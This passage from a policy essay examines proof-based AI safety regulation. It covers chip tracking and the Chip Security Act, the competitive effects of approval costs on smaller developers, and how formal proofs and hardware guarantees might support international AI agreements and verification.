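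Governments could also use the hardware to spy. O'Gara and colleagues accept that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance, suppress legitimate activity and expose trade secrets. They want chips to report only what a rule requires, with limits on who can see and act on the reports.

Location checks show how little a chip may need to reveal. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time t until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

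d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so can't be in mainland China. A slow network can only make the chip look further away than it is. The server learns roughly where the chip is, but nothing about the programs on it. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check does rely on the chip keeping its key secret.

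A licence-checking chip can't offer quite as much privacy, because the regulator has to see a program to approve it. After approval, the chip could compare fingerprints internally and report nothing unless a check failed. This would protect customers' data, but a developer would still have to trust the regulator with its model.

The remaining objection is that foreign customers will buy chips from other suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could instead keep more customers, because governments that could verify where chips were and how they were being used might not need to extend export controls to more countries. They concede that a government would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

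This has some support in Malaysia, one of five countries for which new American rules require an export licence for advanced chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia hardware there, worried that the rules would slow down business with honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

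### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, is the closest American legislation comes to chip enforcement. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chip itself (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A company might therefore comply without any new hardware.

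The bill has moved quickly since news broke in the autumn that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made chip legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Huang has said he did not believe she was an agent and that he never gave her sensitive information.

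Congressional leaders want to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them. None of the three was law by 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group that works on AI security gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

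The industry's opposition has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, Newsroom America reports. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to journalists' questions about it. Foster's account fits Ansari's rating of software location checks as near-term, and Nvidia already has a product that does part of what the requirements call for.

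Nvidia says that product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on each server to send data about the inventory and health of the owner's hardware to a central dashboard, and can also attest to a chip's integrity. The software was optional when Nvidia first described it, which Tom's Hardware thought might limit its use against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin reports that, according to Nvidia, the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but the company has sold millions.

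At a Senate hearing three days later, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent this (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The software doesn't physically stop a stolen chip from working, but it could still help, because a chip that stops reporting gives investigators a reason to visit.

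The Act wouldn't require chips to check licences, and it doesn't address whether the programs they run are safe. It also covers only exported chips, while most leading American developers train their models in the United States. If it passes, it could still lead to some of the groundwork for a licensing system, which would also need secure keys, attestation and a record of who owns each chip.

China objected before any tracking rule existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. The tracking proposal gave them a convenient argument, but they may have had other reasons, since China also wants its companies to use domestic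 chips.

Nvidia now has less to lose in China from a tracking law. It has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. One of the other bills would ban sales of its much more powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The greater commercial risk is in countries that can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. If buyers there choose Huawei's chips to avoid an American off-switch, Nvidia loses the sales and the US government has no way to enforce a proof requirement on those machines.

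## Would a proof requirement protect the largest AI companies?

A proof requirement could also change which companies build AI. Much of the cost of a proof doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has. Suppose approval for one system costs $200 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 50% for one that takes in $400 million. The smaller company might drop the product or sell itself to a rival.

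The larger company could even profit from the rule. If so many competitors left the market that it could raise its prices by 2% without losing customers, it would gain $400 million a year, twice the cost of approval. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stayed and kept competing, prices might hardly change.

Newcomers would also have to find the money before they knew whether they would get approval. If approval costs C and succeeds with probability p, and the product would then earn V, applying makes sense only if

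pV > C.

If C is $200 million, a newcomer with a 50% chance of approval needs a product that would earn more than $400 million, while an experienced company with an 80% chance needs one that would earn more than $250 million.

### Influence and queues

Large companies would probably have more say than small ones over what developers must prove, since they employ many of the people able to judge a specification. An authority that required agents to act through a gate might, for example, choose the command format that one company already uses. That company could start on its proof immediately, while its competitors would first have to rebuild their products.

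Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that supervises it. They most fear that the first company to build superintelligence could capture its national government, which technical safety work would not prevent. They treat the design of better institutions as an open research problem.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline. The Board could refuse an applicant because it thought the public didn't need another airline. An authority that had to accept every valid proof couldn't refuse a company on those grounds, but it could still take years to approve a newcomer's world model.

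Europe's medical device makers already face such delays. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, cite an industry survey in which certification took 19 to 22 months on average. They conclude that a shortage of certifiers benefits larger firms. In one sample, however, small and medium-sized companies waited a median of three months for the review of their technical files to begin, compared with six for large companies, and the review itself took about 14 months for both.

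The same wait can still hurt a small company more. An AI start-up that spent $5 million a month would use up $100 million in 20 months, with nothing to sell and a model that was probably out of date by the end. The EU will limit how long each stage of device certification can take from February 2027, and an AI law could set similar limits.

### Developers of open-weight models

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify a copy. Ball points out that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

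A proof about the original model wouldn't cover a modified copy. If the law held the original developer responsible for later changes, as the first draft of California's SB 1047 did, the developer would need a proof covering every version anyone might make. If the law instead required a new proof from whoever changed the model, the original developer could comply, but a university adapting the model to a minority language might have to pay $200 million for a proof.

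Hardware enforcement could make this easier. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a malicious user couldn't make an open-source AGI break the rules built into the hardware it runs on. If the chip had a proven gate, a modified model wouldn't need a new proof. But a proof requirement that came before such chips would favour companies that keep their weights secret, and customers would lose some of the cheaper alternatives to those companies' products. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the risks they added, though he said this could change.

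### Evidence from medical devices

The economist Ariel Dora Stern studied three decades of American medical device approvals in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first company to bring a new type of device to market spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than later entrants. In an early version of the study, Stern (2014) found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among first entrants than among later ones. For example, if 40% of later entrants were financially constrained, about 19–30% of first entrants would be.

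The first company to seek approval for a new kind of AI agent might well be one of the largest, so this delay could help smaller companies that came later. But a small company with an unusual design would also be a first entrant and would face the same delay.

Stern found that the delay arose mainly because companies didn't know what evidence to submit and officials didn't know how to assess it. A device's technical novelty had little to do with it. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, later applicants got approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. A published formal specification should help even more, because it defines exactly what a developer has to prove. The uncertainty would return whenever a developer needed approval for a new world model.

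In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device but not for similar ones. Approval costs an average of $75 million in the strictest class, which requires clinical trials, and $24 million in the middle class. When the FDA moved a type of device from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of entrants with no previously approved device rose tenfold. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with little regulatory experience, and serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly.

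The effect on entry would probably be in the same direction for AI, though its size might differ. A company that had already had one proof approved would know how to prepare the next, and Rogers found that this kind of knowledge tends to stay inside the firm. The safety result is much less useful because Rogers studied established devices whose risks the FDA had observed for years, and advanced AI agents have no such record. Injury figures also couldn't show whether a rule had reduced the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened.

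Strict testing may be worth some loss of competition. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European medical device rules and found that the stricter American tests produced valuable information. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximized the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and Europe could have gained from more testing. Approval can also help an unknown company win customers who would otherwise trust only a famous brand. A proof that customers can check would be particularly useful for this.

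### Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to small companies as well as large ones. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, particularly Google and Facebook, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

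Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until late 2020, so the rebound may partly reflect weak enforcement. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a second study, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, and that most suppliers lost market share.

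Johnson and his co-authors suggest that websites may favour large suppliers because they expect those suppliers to comply better with the law. AI customers might also favour large suppliers if they could be fined for using an unapproved system. But they would have less reason to if they could look up a supplier's system on a public list of approved systems or run a proof checker themselves. Either would be a clearer test than any the GDPR offered websites.

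The largest estimate of the GDPR's harm to small developers is also the most disputed. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. The result has little bearing on a rule limited to the most powerful AI systems, because few app developers build those. If a legislature required every AI developer to provide a proof, the losses could be worse than under the GDPR, because a proof is much harder to produce than a privacy notice.

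### What AI companies have lobbied for

The leading AI companies have a mixed record on regulation, although critics accuse them of seeking it to keep out competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, and in September it endorsed California's SB 53. That law largely exempts start-ups, so a company trying to shut them out would be unlikely to support it.

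OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. These figures don't show which side the money supported, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight than others.

The split among the large AI companies is clearer in election spending. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He lost to a fellow Democrat after Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, campaigned against him. If the big companies shared a plan to use regulation against smaller ones, they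 would probably not fund opposite sides.

By September their public positions had moved closer together. The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development on September 12, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On September 21, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mills also describes a bipartisan Senate bill, introduced in July, that would let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. If Congress drafted this exemption loosely, it could help the companies act together against outsiders.

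At the start of December, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, though they probably meant showing that the measures work rather than proving it mathematically. No leading company is known to have lobbied for formal proofs.

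VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, saw these requests as a sign that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. The columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had argued in September that big companies don't need to capture such rules because they are the "father of the regulations".

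Whether Amodei's pause would protect Anthropic depends on whom it covers. If a company takes six months to develop each model, a 90-day pause would stretch that to about nine months. A smaller rival that didn't have to pause could use the extra three months to catch up. If every developer had to pause, the leaders would keep their lead, and newcomers would have to pay their staff through the same delay with less money.

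On this evidence, the charge fits some of the companies' conduct but doesn't explain all of it. Executives may sincerely fear what they are building and also expect to profit from regulation. Lawmakers can look at what a proposed rule would cost a newcomer instead of trying to decide which motive is stronger.

### Reusing proofs and sharing their cost

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine large libraries of program parts, each with a proof of what it does. A newcomer could build its gate or sandbox from these parts and prove only what was new. A government could pay for the library, or spread the whole cost of approval across companies through a levy on revenue.

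| Arrangement | Company with $20 billion in revenue | Company with $400 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own approval | $200 million (1%) | $200 million (50%) |
| A public library covers 90% of the work | $20 million (0.1%) | $20 million (5%) |
| A levy covers both approvals | $392 million (2%) | $8 million (2%) |

With the library, the smaller company would still spend 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger one, but 5% is much easier to survive. The levy would remove the difference. However, the larger company would then pay for its rival's approval, and neither would have much reason to keep its own costs down.

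A library also can't supply the whole proof. Two parts can each meet their specifications and still fail together, for instance if one measures time in seconds and the other in milliseconds. A newcomer would still have to prove that its parts work together, and might need a new world model for its product.

AI should make safety proofs cheaper to produce, but the largest AI companies own some of the best systems for writing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted customers from using their models to develop competing ones. If they applied those terms to safety proofs, a newcomer could have trouble buying the help it needed. A regulator could prevent this by requiring equal access to proof-writing tools or by funding public ones.

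Checking a proof takes little computation, especially if the operating system remembers which proofs it has already checked, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest. But that doesn't make it less expensive to write a proof or get a specification approved.

### Rules triggered by a company's research spending

A law could exempt small developers instead of making approval cheaper. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model do this badly, partly because they cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes basing the threshold on the company instead. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

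They counted five to ten American companies building frontier systems at the time, so a regulator could concentrate on a short list. They expect this list to change more slowly than the models do. They also reject dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for regulation, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for such capabilities.

A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that these tricks would be obvious in such a small industry.

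This largely answers the objection about start-ups, but it creates a problem for companies near the threshold. If approval costs $200 million, a company that raises its research budget from $990 million to $1.01 billion pays $220 million for $20 million of extra research. Such a company might stop growing or sell itself to one already above the threshold. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties, for example by requiring a safety case at $1 billion and a formal proof at $3 billion.

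The exemption also leaves a safety gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. The gap is more serious for a proof requirement than for a rule about publishing information, because a proof requirement is meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single system might cause.

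A legislature could narrow the gap by offering small developers free tests for dangerous capabilities and making the tests a condition of release. If a model showed such capabilities, its developer, large or small, would need a proof, and the levy could pay for it. Small companies would then avoid most of the cost, but the public would rely on imperfect tests to find the dangerous models.

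## Could proofs of safety be terms of an international agreement?

A government would find it easier to impose a costly proof requirement on its own companies if rival countries did the same. Each country would then need to know that the others were complying, and a formal proof seems unusually well suited to showing this.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will deploy an AI agent without a proof that its off-switch works. An American laboratory sends its proof to China. Chinese engineers can check it with a program they wrote themselves, so they don't have to trust the laboratory, the officials who approved the system or the American proof checker. Necula designed proof-carrying code for a similar situation, in which a host receives code from a producer it doesn't trust. Test results would be less reassuring, because Chinese officials would have to believe that the laboratory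 had run the tests honestly and reported the bad results too.

However, even a flawless proof applies only to the system it describes. The Chinese government would still want to know whether American data centres were running that system or a version with the off-switch disabled, and whether they were also running undisclosed systems.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and monitor storage areas with cameras. They look for the loss of enough material to make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. This requires an accurate tally of a substance that is hard to make and hide, but not a proof of how a reactor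 will behave.

Inspectors couldn't count AI models in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying it leaves the original in place. Chips are more like plutonium. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are even easier to manage because manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them.

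Nuclear inspections can also fail when inspectors check only what a country declares. During the 1980s Iraq let the IAEA verify its declared material while it ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity, though countries can decline to sign it. A country could cheat on a proof requirement in the same way, by providing valid proofs for every system it declared while running others in a secret data centre.

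### Aguirre's four steps

Aguirre sets out a route to an international agreement in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. It begins with the US government asking every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to pause any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations. The government would urge other countries to do the same, and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused.

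Within about a year, the United States would also require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second (roughly a thousand H100 chips) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Each country would hold its chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and data-centre operators would report their computing to the agency as well as to their own government. In the last step, the chips themselves would report to the agency, and the members would agree on limits that are legally binding in every member country.

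The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". This is the only role proofs have in the plan. Nobody needs one to join or comply with the agreement, so the plan would still work if proofs about general-purpose AI turned out to be impossible.

But if a laboratory proves that one system trained with 10²⁸ operations is safe, raising the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ would also permit unproven systems of that size. It would be safer for the agency to keep the cap at 10²⁷ and exempt the proven system. This part of the agreement would then require a proof of safety for any system above the cap. McCluskey's objection to proof-checking chips applies here too, because the cap would forbid the laboratory to train the network it needed to study.

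### Treaties that prohibit instead of certify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the other approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so clusters below the size limit would be too slow to matter much. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, since better algorithms would undermine the cap.

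A limit on training is easier to police than a proof requirement. If inspectors find 10,000 chips training a model past the limit, they don't need to know what the model does to establish a violation. Under a treaty that required proofs, they would have to identify the program, match it to an approved proof and check that the operator was meeting any conditions. Aguirre allows for this difference by asking that prohibited development be defined as clearly as possible, while expecting many grey areas in the rules for permitted systems.

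The ban on research is much harder to police than the cap, because two people with a whiteboard can violate it. A proof requirement could permit research, but it would then depend on catching every dangerous system before it is deployed.

The Institute intends its ban to last until people can develop superintelligence without the risks the ban is meant to prevent. As with the domestic bans, a proof might help persuade governments that this had become possible, but it wouldn't entitle a developer to approval.

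### Declared and undeclared computing

Two studies from July 2025 examine how countries could check one another's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into showing that declared computing follows the rules and showing that there is no undeclared computing. They split each part into two tasks, and a proof of safety helps with only one of the four.

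| Computing | What inspectors have to establish | Does a safety proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Developers produced their models and outputs in the way they claim | No, because a proof about a program doesn't show who ran it or when |
| Declared | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Yes, for any property in the specification |
| Undeclared | The declarations cover everything that known data centres did | No |
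| Undeclared | Nobody has a hidden data centre, or enough scattered chips to break the rules | No |

Baker and colleagues point out that much of this work is the same under any rule. Inspectors have to identify the models, data and code that a country used, and can then run whatever tests the treaty requires. A treaty could therefore first require a test of how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and later require a proof instead, once developers could supply one. Inspectors would keep most of their equipment and procedures. Baker and colleagues also accept that verification can't show whether a rule is good, so the parties would still face the usual difficulty of choosing a specification.

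The other study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which agreements countries could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious work. It pessimistically assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

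Even so, Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common purpose. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, such as a requirement for proof of safety, but probably could after the five years. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply but can't show what the chips are calculating, so the host country has to cooperate. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, for both political and technical reasons.

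### Six layers of assurance

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
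| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and secure computers rerun parts of the declared work | Engineers could fit them to existing data centres | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
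| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | A country may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

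In their view, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and if several were used, some would catch violations that others missed. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it about 0.07% of the time.

But Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get round the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. On the same assumptions, the three layers that rely on people would miss a violation 2.7% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because neither the interviews nor the whistleblower programme would work against a small, loyal staff. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have a 13% chance of staying secret, and one with 20 people an 82% chance. As AI does more of the research,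 secret projects will need fewer people.

None of the layers relies on a proof that an AI system is safe, but proofs could make the inspection equipment more trustworthy. A network tap's function is narrow enough for engineers to specify exactly. For example, the tap might have to report only whether the data match the declared work, and send nothing else out of the building. Before a country let a rival's tap into its data centres, it could check a proof that the tap meets this specification. At least for now, this may be a more practical use of formal verification in a treaty than proofs about the AI systems.

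### Flexible hardware guarantees between countries

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival countries could share the guarantee processors described earlier, which sit beside AI chips and check what they do. An international body would set a standard design, oversee production, and keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. It would also decide which chips are powerful enough to need oversight. National intelligence agencies would look for violations and would probably report them to the international body.

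Countries have to believe that the design contains no back door. Adapting a commercial security chip would be quickest, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that many commercial designs could withstand attack by a government. They find open-source components more promising, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Countries that still feared a hidden weakness, like the one in a random-number generator that NIST standardized, might insist on developing a new design together and justifying every choice.

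If two blocs can't work together even that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be useless unless the other had it too, and other countries would only have to trust the two blocs not to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. However, a bloc that had secretly built its processor to give wrong answers on command could shut down the other side's chips.

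Aarne and Petrie think engineers can formally verify this hardware's software and the logical design of its processor, but the tamper-resistant enclosure is much less suitable for proof. So each bloc might have to make its own enclosure, with one placed inside another.

In some of the agreements Aarne and Petrie consider, the chips only supply evidence, while in others they enforce a shared set of rules. A proof requirement could be one of those rules, in which case the chips would not run a large model without a certificate issued under the treaty. Changes to the rules would expire after a limited time, and a baseline set would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but they expect the most powerful models to pose most of the danger to international security. This argument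 is weaker if better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models.

### What the parties would have to settle

A treaty would need a common specification. American and Chinese officials could probably agree that an AI system must not copy itself to machines outside an approved list. They would be less likely to agree on what counts as harmful speech. If one country required companies to hand over certain messages and another prohibited it, no system could satisfy both. The shared specification would therefore have to be short, perhaps covering only shutdown, self-copying and access to weapons. The parties would also need a shared world model, and a country might not want to describe its power grid to a rival in the detail a proof would require.

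Every country could run the proof checker itself, but reassessing every specification and world model in each country would be slow. Aviation regulators avoid this kind of repetition by accepting much of one another's work. That arrangement depends on trust, and regulators can quickly lose trust in one another. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

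Developers would also want to keep their models secret from a rival country. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. A developer could send an encrypted model there with its proof, and inspectors would learn only whether the proof was valid and whether the model's fingerprint matched that of the model in use elsewhere. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed a similar method for nuclear material from weapons. An instrument would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show inspectors only a green or red light. The United States and Russia never used it. They might be just as reluctant to submit military AI to outside checks, but a treaty that exempted it would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

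A country that considered only costs and benefits would comply if

d × L > G,

where d is the chance that the others detect a violation, L the loss they would then impose and G the gain from cheating. If d is 80% and sanctions would cost $500 billion, the treaty deters any violation worth less than $400 billion. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might value it far above that, so the others would have to find a violation early enough to stop it. They might have months to catch a breach of a training cap but only minutes to catch an unproven deployment, so they would probably want both rules.

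The treaty should also distinguish cheating from honest error. If a valid proof rests on a world model that turns out to be wrong, the country that approved the system may have followed every rule. Other countries would want the system withdrawn, but sanctions would discourage countries from reporting their own mistakes. By contrast, nuclear inspectors can presume that a refused inspection indicates a violation, and an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach, as Baker and colleagues note.

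Aguirre would deny high-end chips to countries outside the agreement to put pressure on them, and would offer members technical help. Denying chips works only while the members control the supply, so it would be much more effective if both the United States and China were members. Countries could also restrict access to their markets, as President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed in a video message on 23 November, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Smaller countries may have other demands. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a condition of sale should be that her government can cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, so a proof that the off-switch works would be useful to her only if Barbados could use it.

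### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

Governments have started to call for international verification of AI safety. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for compulsory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification" and convene countries when AI reached certain capability levels. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China.

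The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by Macron. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

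Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an early list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

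UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urging countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

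The Paris Call and the September call don't mention formal proof or mathematical guarantees, and neither do accounts of Guterres's proposal. The Dutch and French copies of the Paris Call list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy omits it. In diplomacy, "verification" usually means checking that countries are keeping an agreement, which inspectors could do without any proof about an AI system.

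The United States and China have negotiated mainly with each other. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while President Trump resisted curbs. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

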